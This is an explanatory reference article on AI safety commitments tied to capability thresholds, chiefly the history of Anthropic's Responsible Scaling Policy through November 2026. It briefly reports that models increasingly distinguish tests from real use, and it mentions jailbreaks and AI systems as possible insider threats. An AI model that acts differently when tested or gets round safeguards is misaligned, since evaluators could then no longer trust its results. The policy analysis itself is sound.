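# Binding safety obligations tied to AI capability milestones

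## How a safety obligation is tied to a capability milestone

A capability-based safety obligation is a rule or promise that requires an AI developer to have specified safety measures in place once its model can do a specified dangerous thing. Companies began publishing such promises in 2023, and several legislatures have since passed related duties into law. Strong safeguards cost money and slow products down, and people disagree about how soon models will be dangerous enough to need them. A conditional rule settles in advance what will follow if the danger appears, so nobody has to agree on a forecast first. The drawback is that a duty that starts with a future event is easy to put off. A model that has just crossed a threshold is also likely to be its developer's newest and most valuable product.

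A safety obligation tied to a capability milestone is usually called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and explained it at length in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He defines it as a commitment that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them.

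Karnofsky's main example is a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model has the capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 per cent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone with a copy can remove the model's trained refusals. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it. Because a company could not keep such a model after building it, Karnofsky expects the rule to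 make companies pause development once there are signs that the capability is near.

People who disagree about when AI models will reach a capability milestone can still agree to a safety obligation that takes effect when they do. Someone who thinks the milestone is decades away can accept the obligation because they expect to pay for little more than some testing, while someone who expects it next year can accept it because the obligation would apply soon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds.

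### The six parts of a conditional rule

Any rule that ties a safety obligation to a capability milestone has six parts: a trigger, a duty, a deadline, an assessor who decides whether the trigger has occurred, a consequence for breach, and someone with the power to change the rule. A text can specify one part exactly and leave out another. The table compares Karnofsky's example with an invented statute.

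| Part | Karnofsky's weapon example | An invented statute |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can guide a novice to a weapon of mass destruction | The developer used more than 10^26 calculations in training |
| Duty | Keep the advice from users and the weights from thieves | Commission an independent security audit |
| Due time | Before the developer releases or stores the model | Within twelve months of release |
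| Assessor | Left open | A government agency |
| Consequence of breach | None in the commitment itself | A fine |
| Who may change the rule | The company or regulator that adopted it | The legislature |

The blanks in the middle column are typical of voluntary promises. In most such promises, the developer tests its own model and judges the result. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable. Self-assessment has a poor record elsewhere in AI law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points to an earlier New York rule on AI that let regulated firms decide whether it covered them, and as a result hardly any complied.

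Karnofsky wrote in his paper that nobody should expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that the scheme would in the long run need regulation and qualified outside auditors. A voluntary promise puts pressure on a company through the embarrassment of breaking it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay he published after joining the AI developer Anthropic, Karnofsky describes the original aim as a "forcing function", meaning that a company that has publicly named a standard will work hard to meet it, even where nothing compels it to.

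The sharpest dispute is over a company's power to change its own rule. All twelve of the policies that METR compared include provisions for revising them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing under condition X if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. In the critic's view, the decision then depends on whether the company's leaders think a pause is a good idea at the time. Karnofsky replied that a rigid commitment helps only if its drafters predicted the future well. Otherwise, he argued, staff spend their effort meeting the letter of a requirement that no longer does much for safety. He added that his writing on the subject had always relied on eventual regulation and allowed for escape clauses.

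Both points can be true, and they lead to different remedies. Karnofsky has a good case for letting somebody revise the rule, since the 2024 paper warned that many of its tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. That warning is a much weaker reason to give the power to the party that would save money by relaxing the rule.

### Capability evaluations as triggers

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, run by a developer or an outside body to learn whether the model has reached or come close to a threshold. In the weapon example, the ideal test, which nobody could run, would give determined amateurs basic equipment, enough time and the model, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare their success with that of a group given the same equipment and time but not the model.

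Karnofsky works down from there to practical tests. Volunteers can attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps, using a pathogen that does not spread between humans. A human expert can stand in for a future model over chat, which shows where advice helps most and produces transcripts for quicker automated tests. The easiest tests to run are written questions in biology and chemistry, and most evaluations in 2024 were of this sort. Doing badly on easy questions shows that a model would make a poor weapons adviser, but doing well on them does not show that it would make a good one.

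Test results can understate or overstate a model's capabilities. A model may look harmless because the testers prompted it poorly or gave it no tools, and it may look dangerous because its training data contained something close to the test. Drafters can allow for understatement with a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests suggest the capability is near, before anyone has shown that the model has it.

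Chris Painter, METR's policy director, calls the reasoning behind these tests an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous thing. To make the argument properly, testers set harder and harder tasks until the model fails. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, warned that this was getting difficult. METR had built AI-research tasks meant to fill an expert's eight-hour day, and models already performed about as well on them as the human experts had after two hours. He expected that models might soon stop failing even tasks of that length. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several developers applied extra safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Models had also begun to distinguish tests from real use more often, which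 makes a reassuring result weaker evidence of safety.

The wording of a trigger affects when the duty takes effect. The condition "the developer cannot show that the model lacks capability X" can be met long before "the model has capability X". In a 2026 essay, Karnofsky calls the interval a grey zone, in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but has no compelling evidence that it is high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous. If a rule requires proof of danger, its duty could fail to apply for that whole interval.

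### Compute thresholds as triggers

The main alternative is to count the calculations used to train the model. Engineers count them in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a basic arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is what Bommasani and colleagues call a simple decision rule, which compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies heavier duties to whoever exceeds it. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used 10^26.

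A major advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for it anyway. Evaluation results are available only once there is a model to test. Bommasani and colleagues argue that it is difficult to require a developer to do something before anyone can know whether the requirement applies. For instance, a rule on how a developer handles its training data is of little use if it is triggered by a measurement taken after release. There are also fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, while experts still dispute how to measure dangerous capabilities.

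Compute is a rough guide to danger, though. Training methods improve each year, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Developers also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each answer, which the training total doesn't include. The total also doesn't show who will use the model or for what. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat an evaluation, but checking its training total may require monitoring the data centre. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold works best as a simple first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and that lawmakers should be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the number.

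### Preconditions and follow-up duties

A precondition, such as Karnofsky's rule, is a duty the developer must meet before it may train, use or release a model. A follow-up duty, such as the audit in the invented statute, is one it must meet after release, usually by a deadline.

Preconditions can apply at different stages. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, requires models that reach its "High" level to have safeguards against severe harm before they are released, and models at its "Critical" level to have safeguards while they are still being developed. A rule that applies earlier has to depend more on forecasts, buffers or compute, because the definitive test does not exist yet.

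Delay also affects different people under the two kinds of duty. Until a precondition is met, the developer earns nothing from the product, so it loses revenue every month and has a reason to hurry its safety team. With a follow-up duty, the product is already on sale, so lateness costs the developer nothing until somebody enforces the deadline, and may even save it money, while the public bears the risk. To put real pressure on the developer, an agency has to threaten to withdraw a product that customers have come to depend on. Follow-up duties are still useful because some facts about a model emerge only when large numbers of people use it, but they need a much more credible penalty to achieve the same result.

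### Five forms of deferral

Deferral here means putting off a safety duty in any of five ways. An invented AI developer, Alder, can illustrate all five. Alder has promised that before it releases any model able to help a novice make a nerve agent, it will have a tested filter running that blocks requests for that help.

The plainest route is to miss the duty. Alder releases the model in March and switches the filter on in June.

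Alder could instead leave the duty undefined. Its policy calls for "appropriate safeguards" at the next threshold, and Alder promises details in a later edition but does not publish one. Real policies have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that one developer promises to delay release until it has mitigated the risks, but does not specify a level of safeguard performance that would put development on hold.

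Alder can also change the trigger, or decline to declare that the model has reached it. For example, if its testers find that the model guides novices through seven of the ten steps, managers can decide that the threshold had always meant all ten. Less noticeably, Alder can postpone the test.

The fourth route is to make the duty non-binding, as Alder does by changing "will" to "aims to" in the next edition. A competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals go ahead without equivalent ones, can have the same effect without a new edition, because the permission is already in the text.

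Finally, lawmakers can postpone the duty. Suppose parliament had written Alder's promise into a statute due to take effect in January. In December, companies complain that they are not ready, and parliament moves the date back by two years.

Alder has broken a rule only in the first case. In the other four it can truthfully report full compliance, so counting violations is a poor way to measure whether safety work happens on time. Some of these changes may be justified. A threshold may have been set in the wrong place, or a legislature may find that the standard a law refers to does not exist yet. The changes still count as deferral because the capability arrives and the safeguard comes later than the original rule required.

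### What it costs to wait

Some arithmetic shows how strong the pull towards deferral can be. The calculation is this reference's own illustration, and the figures are invented.

A developer has finished a model that has crossed a threshold. Having it on the market is worth *v* a month. The required safeguards need *m* more months. If the developer releases the model now, without them, a regulator detects and punishes the breach with probability *q*, and the penalty is *F*. Early release therefore brings in *vm* more than waiting does, at an expected cost of *qF*. Waiting pays only if

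*qF* > *vm*, which is the same as *F* > *vm*/*q*.

Suppose *v* is $500 million, *m* is 3 and *q* is 0.2. Waiting costs the developer $1.5 billion, so the penalty must exceed $1.5 billion ÷ 0.2, or $7.5 billion, to make waiting the better choice. If the safeguards take a year, the threshold rises to $30 billion. If better detection raises *q* to 0.5, the three-month threshold falls to $3 billion. A law that capped the fine at $1 billion would fail even if punishment were certain, because the fine would be smaller than the revenue from three months of early sales.

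Suppose the regulator can also block releases. The effect depends largely on when it can act. If it can only order a model off the market, does so as soon as it detects a breach, and still detects one breach in five, the developer keeps its early revenue in the other four cases. The developer's expected gain is then (1 − *q*)*vm*, or $1.2 billion. The penalty must exceed $1.2 billion ÷ 0.2, or $6 billion, which is only slightly less than it would need to be without the power to block releases.

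Requiring prior approval changes the developer's incentives far more. If the developer cannot sell the model until the regulator has seen the safeguards working, early release earns nothing and the size of the fine hardly matters. Each month that the safeguards are late then costs the developer $500 million, which gives it a strong motive to finish them. The regulator also no longer has to detect violations, because the developer must apply for approval before it can sell.

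A developer that needs approval only above a capability threshold, and that judges for itself whether its model is above it, can still save the same $1.5 billion by finding that the model falls just short. Large fines punish only the open breach, so they also make the other four routes more attractive by comparison. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave this kind of incentive as one reason for rewriting its safety policy: declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a motive not to do so.

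The model leaves out several reasons to wait and one reason not to. A company that breaks a public safety promise may lose customers, its reputation with them, and employees who joined because of the promise. If someone uses its AI system to cause a disaster, victims may sue for far more than any fine. The developer can also suffer the harm directly, for example when thieves copy a poorly guarded system and sell access to it. But customers who switch to a rival during the three months may never return, in which case waiting costs more than *vm*.

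The calculation also treats *m* as fixed, but an early enough commitment can shrink it. Painter says he has seen these policies lead companies to hire and spend on security and safety work they would not otherwise have done, because managers realise that missing safeguards could delay a product. If a developer starts its safeguards three months sooner, they are ready on release day, so *m* is zero and the developer loses no revenue by keeping its promise.

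## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first company framework of this kind and has the longest record. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, from 1.0 to 3.4, in less than three years. In that time Anthropic put one set of promised safeguards in place and withdrew its promise to pause at later thresholds. Less than nine months after the withdrawal, it declared that it had reached one of those thresholds.

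### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level set out the safeguards required for a given degree of danger. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic later described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

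From the start, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, made this competitor clause much easier to use, since a rival only had to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to regulate in that case. Williams and Freund point out that the clause, which sat in a footnote, made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

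Anthropic specified safeguards only up to ASL-3, but it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. This was a sensible precaution because it committed Anthropic to writing the ASL-4 safeguards before they came due.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of the model guiding a novice to a weapon was low. It had not shown that the model could do this. More than nine months later, after much further research, including a randomised controlled trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Opus 4 remained in what he calls the grey zone throughout, with the extra safeguards running.

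The most visible of these safeguards are classifier guards, automated filters that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also controls which trusted users may bypass the filters, and it pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Karnofsky, who advised on carrying out the policy, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. The work involved departments that had other priorities. Engineers had to build the filters into production systems and keep them cheap to run, and other staff had to handle complaints about false alarms, judge requests for exemptions and make sure that partner companies ran the same filters. The people coordinating the work could cite a published commitment when they asked these departments for help.

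Anthropic's published report justifying its ASL-3 safeguards had a similar effect. According to Karnofsky, when staff proposed weakening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky is an insider, and he is unsure whether jailbreak resistance on these few topics deserved so much of the company's energy. His account is still the best evidence in the policy's history that a conditional promise can get safety work done on time.

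The record on security is weaker. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. It no longer required ASL-3 security to protect the model's weights from theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process them. The exclusion is defensible, since ASL-3 is mainly about amateurs and small groups, and an insider with that access is among the hardest thieves to stop. The timing is much harder to defend, because Anthropic removed part of a duty shortly before it had to meet it.

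Karnofsky concedes that people at Anthropic were confused about what ASL-3 security required. He says the goal could be read as achievable but not very ambitious, or as ambitious but not reasonably achievable. He credits the policy with making the company hire more security staff and concentrate on protecting model weights. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data can leave Anthropic's network, which slows down anyone trying to copy a very large file. He considers the hiring good but sees both benefits and drawbacks in the narrower focus, because the same effort might have gone into protecting against a wider range of threats.

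The release of Opus 4 was also the point by which Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4. It had not done so, and critics accused it of backtracking. Anthropic had dropped the promise in an earlier revision, promising instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into levels, so having to define each next level would add needless complexity.

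That fairly answers the charge that Anthropic broke a rule then in force. But the 2023 promise was meant to get the next safeguards written down before anyone needed them, and the replacement set no date for doing that. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards and deleted its references to them in version 3.0.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause

Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026 and removed the language that implied a pause. It divided the old commitments into two groups. The first contains what Anthropic says it will do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons. The second contains its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

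The most expensive security measures are now in the second group. They correspond roughly to Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which means protecting a model's weights from theft by states. Under the old policy, this was the ASL-4 security standard, which Anthropic presented as its own commitment.

Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones that pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the risk rivals already create, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints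 directors. A third party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

The new policy changes how competitors affect Anthropic's safeguards. Under version 2, Anthropic started from demanding safeguards and could relax them if rivals were less careful. It now starts from more modest ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are demonstrably more effective, provided the cost is comparable. Anthropic can now proceed without the stronger safeguards by default, whereas previously it would have had to announce that it was invoking an exception.

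Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in operation. The change affected future duties, which were also likely to be the most burdensome. They add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, mainly argues that the danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do. If the most careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic gives the same reason in the policy but concedes that such a situation "has not yet arisen".

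Karnofsky also thought that Anthropic could not meet the old targets in time. Early in 2026 the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the weights against state-backed thieves that soon without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same. He believes that public goals motivate people when they are ambitious but achievable. The jailbreak work was both, but Anthropic had set the ASL-4 targets by asking in the abstract what would make the risk low, without checking whether they were feasible.

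This strengthened the incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Karnofsky says that if Anthropic had published Risk Reports under the old policy, its staff would constantly have had to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were adequate, because any other conclusion would have had drastic consequences. He expected franker reports once their conclusions had less drastic consequences.

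Karnofsky accepted that a pause by a leading developer could be a powerful warning in some circumstances, but he expected that in the politics of early 2026 it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He argued that the leader of a race is usually the most credible party to propose a draw. He did not rule out a unilateral pause, but he doubted that anyone could specify in advance when one would be wise, so he preferred to leave the company free to decide.

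One reader of Karnofsky's essay criticized the collective-action argument for assuming that some developers are careful by nature, when carefulness is a matter of what a developer does. On this view, a company that always keeps pace with its least careful rival is no longer the careful one. Karnofsky's argument therefore holds only if Anthropic behaves noticeably better than its rivals in ways that don't slow it down. The jailbreak work is some evidence that it can, but Karnofsky himself says the most serious security measures would slow it down a great deal.

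### Reactions from GovAI and from people who had relied on the pause

Williams and Freund wrote their assessment for the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but it represents their own views. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have drawn more attention than a worrying paragraph in a Risk Report. They became more positive as they studied the details. If Anthropic had kept the promise to pause, it could have either fallen behind competitors or used the competitor clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They thought it better to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks.

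They would still have liked firmer commitments that would place little burden on the company, such as a minimum level of staffing for the Roadmap's safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own frameworks without adopting the new reports. Under version 3.0, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

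Some people had taken the pause as a firm promise. In the online discussion of Karnofsky's essay, one critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky acknowledged that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for that. He also said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

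The critics have the stronger argument. If employees used the promise to reassure outsiders, it brought Anthropic goodwill, and perhaps recruits, for more than two years before the company had to give anything up to keep it at the higher thresholds. Careful readers could find the condition in the footnote, but the critic says Anthropic's staff did not mention any such condition to him.

The argument was still going on in the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, lists complaints from Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation. Calvin criticized version 3.0 and objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework for its legal duties, with nothing binding on how it uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including strict biological filters and a delay to its Mythos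 model. Both men cite real events, but Amodei's examples show Anthropic making sacrifices when its leaders judged that it should, while Calvin was asking what would bind the company if they judged otherwise.

### How Anthropic defined research acceleration

The first serious test of version 3.0 concerned AI systems that speed up AI research. If models help build better models, every other dangerous capability may arrive sooner than safety staff expect. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research capability several times and has also changed the obligation attached to it.

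| Version | Threshold | What Anthropic undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2, lower level | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels |
| 2, upper level | A model can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", roughly two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Meet ASL-4 security, which it never clearly defined |
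| 3.0 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap |
| 3.4 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that probably include automated research | Carry out five company plans |

Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic illustrates the doubling in version 3.4 with a normal year in which developers use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, two normal years of growth happen in one, and effective scale grows by 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity is different and usually has a smaller effect, because doubling the input does not necessarily double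 the rate of progress.

Anthropic measures the doubling against two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, as opposed to extra staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The second baseline makes the threshold harder to reach. But Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, so it can declare the threshold met based on a forecast.

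### What METR found

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's first Risk Report in May and concluded that it did not adequately support its finding on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and how the company had framed them.

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic described a speedup much closer to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

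METR saw both versions and calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

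Karnofsky's prediction of greater frankness held up poorly here. Anthropic no longer risked a pause by declaring that it had reached the threshold, yet it was still less candid with the public than with METR. Staff recorded their doubts in the private report, so his prediction may have held inside the company, but this frankness was less useful to the outsiders who were supposed to hold the company to account.

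METR published a larger study on the same day as the review, 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

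The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

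The estimate depends heavily on how it is calculated. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

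The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. The steady acceleration shows up only when the analyst includes unreleased models too. An outsider therefore could not have detected this trigger from public information.

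METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-reports are weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, productivity would have risen twelvefold while pace only doubled, which would show why Anthropic measures the two separately.

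These figures do not show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The central estimate of 1.9 is just below the required factor of two, and the interval extends well above and below it. METR also used the period up to October 2025 as its baseline, while Anthropic's definition requires a baseline without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping by 2025, METR's method would understate the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the study, read it alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

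Other researchers can do little to check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under its policy.

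### The declaration of November 2026

Anthropic declared the threshold in a document for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The document was an S-1, the registration statement that a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before such a sale in the United States. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph.

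In the original filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it amended this to say that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it reported a "determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had observed in current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

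The system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated the day before. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of Anthropic's research.

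Anthropic had good reasons to rely on a forecast. Benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it has been done, and Anthropic had just admitted to missing one. A company that wanted to delay could have cited METR's interval as a respectable excuse to wait for a clearer measurement. To that extent, the declaration supports Karnofsky's view that a company will declare a threshold more readily when doing so is less burdensome.

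But outsiders cannot test the forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. He found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The choice of a registration statement may also be significant, because investors can sue a company over material misstatements or omissions in one, while nobody has a comparable remedy for a vague sentence in a voluntary safety policy. There is no public evidence that fear of liability prompted the amendments, but omitting material information from the filing could have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits.

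### Which duties fell due

Version 3.4 sets out what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold alongside what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Only the middle column of this table applies to Anthropic regardless of what its competitors do.

| Subject | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security | Argue convincingly that even teams backed by leading states could not use stolen weights to make a catastrophe significantly more likely, which probably requires RAND Security Level 4 |
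| Insiders | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff and from AI systems | Argue convincingly that even employees with the fullest access, up to the chief executive, gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe |
| The models' own behaviour | Assess it systematically, partly with methods that examine a model's internal workings | Argue convincingly that the models have no dangerous goals from training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |
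| Misuse by customers | Find jailbreaks better than all the participants in its reward programme put together | Make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could jailbreak the models reliably |
| Disclosure | Publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one qualified and disinterested outsider | No separate item |

Anthropic gave no deadlines for these plans in the policy's table, and none of them is a precondition for training or releasing a model. In the 10 November filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

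The clearest new duty is the outside review. Karnofsky said in February that Anthropic hoped to arrange such reviews soon but had committed to them only at a very high level of capability, which this threshold marks. METR had already reviewed two Risk Reports voluntarily, so Anthropic had some experience with outside review before it was required.

By its own account, Anthropic had also finished one of the other plans. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company completed its goal for internal jailbreak testing. Anthropic had built an automated system and compared it with the reward programmes the company ran between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered only the filters for biological weapons, while the plan in the policy refers to Anthropic's deployment safeguards in general. Even so, finishing a dated public goal early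 is the kind of result Karnofsky hoped the Roadmap would produce.

Version 2 would have required much more. A model that could double the pace of progress would have triggered the ASL-4 security standard, and Anthropic would have had to meet it, pause, or publicly invoke the competitor clause. The November declaration concerned expected models, so this duty might not have applied that day, but it would have been close to applying. Karnofsky reported that Anthropic's leaders thought the company might cross such a threshold within two years, an estimate that was, if anything, too cautious. Anthropic removed its most demanding duty less than nine months before it expected to trigger it, which counts in this reference as deferral by making a duty non-binding.

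In October, thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the original filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. But on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. The company now bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research.

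These steps were a greater sacrifice for Anthropic than anything version 3.4 required. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if not satisfied with its progress by January.

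In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation to pace the whole industry but still describes pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The delay therefore depends on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, as the critics of version 3.0 said any pause would. Amodei presents the company's measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

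## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Critical cyber threshold

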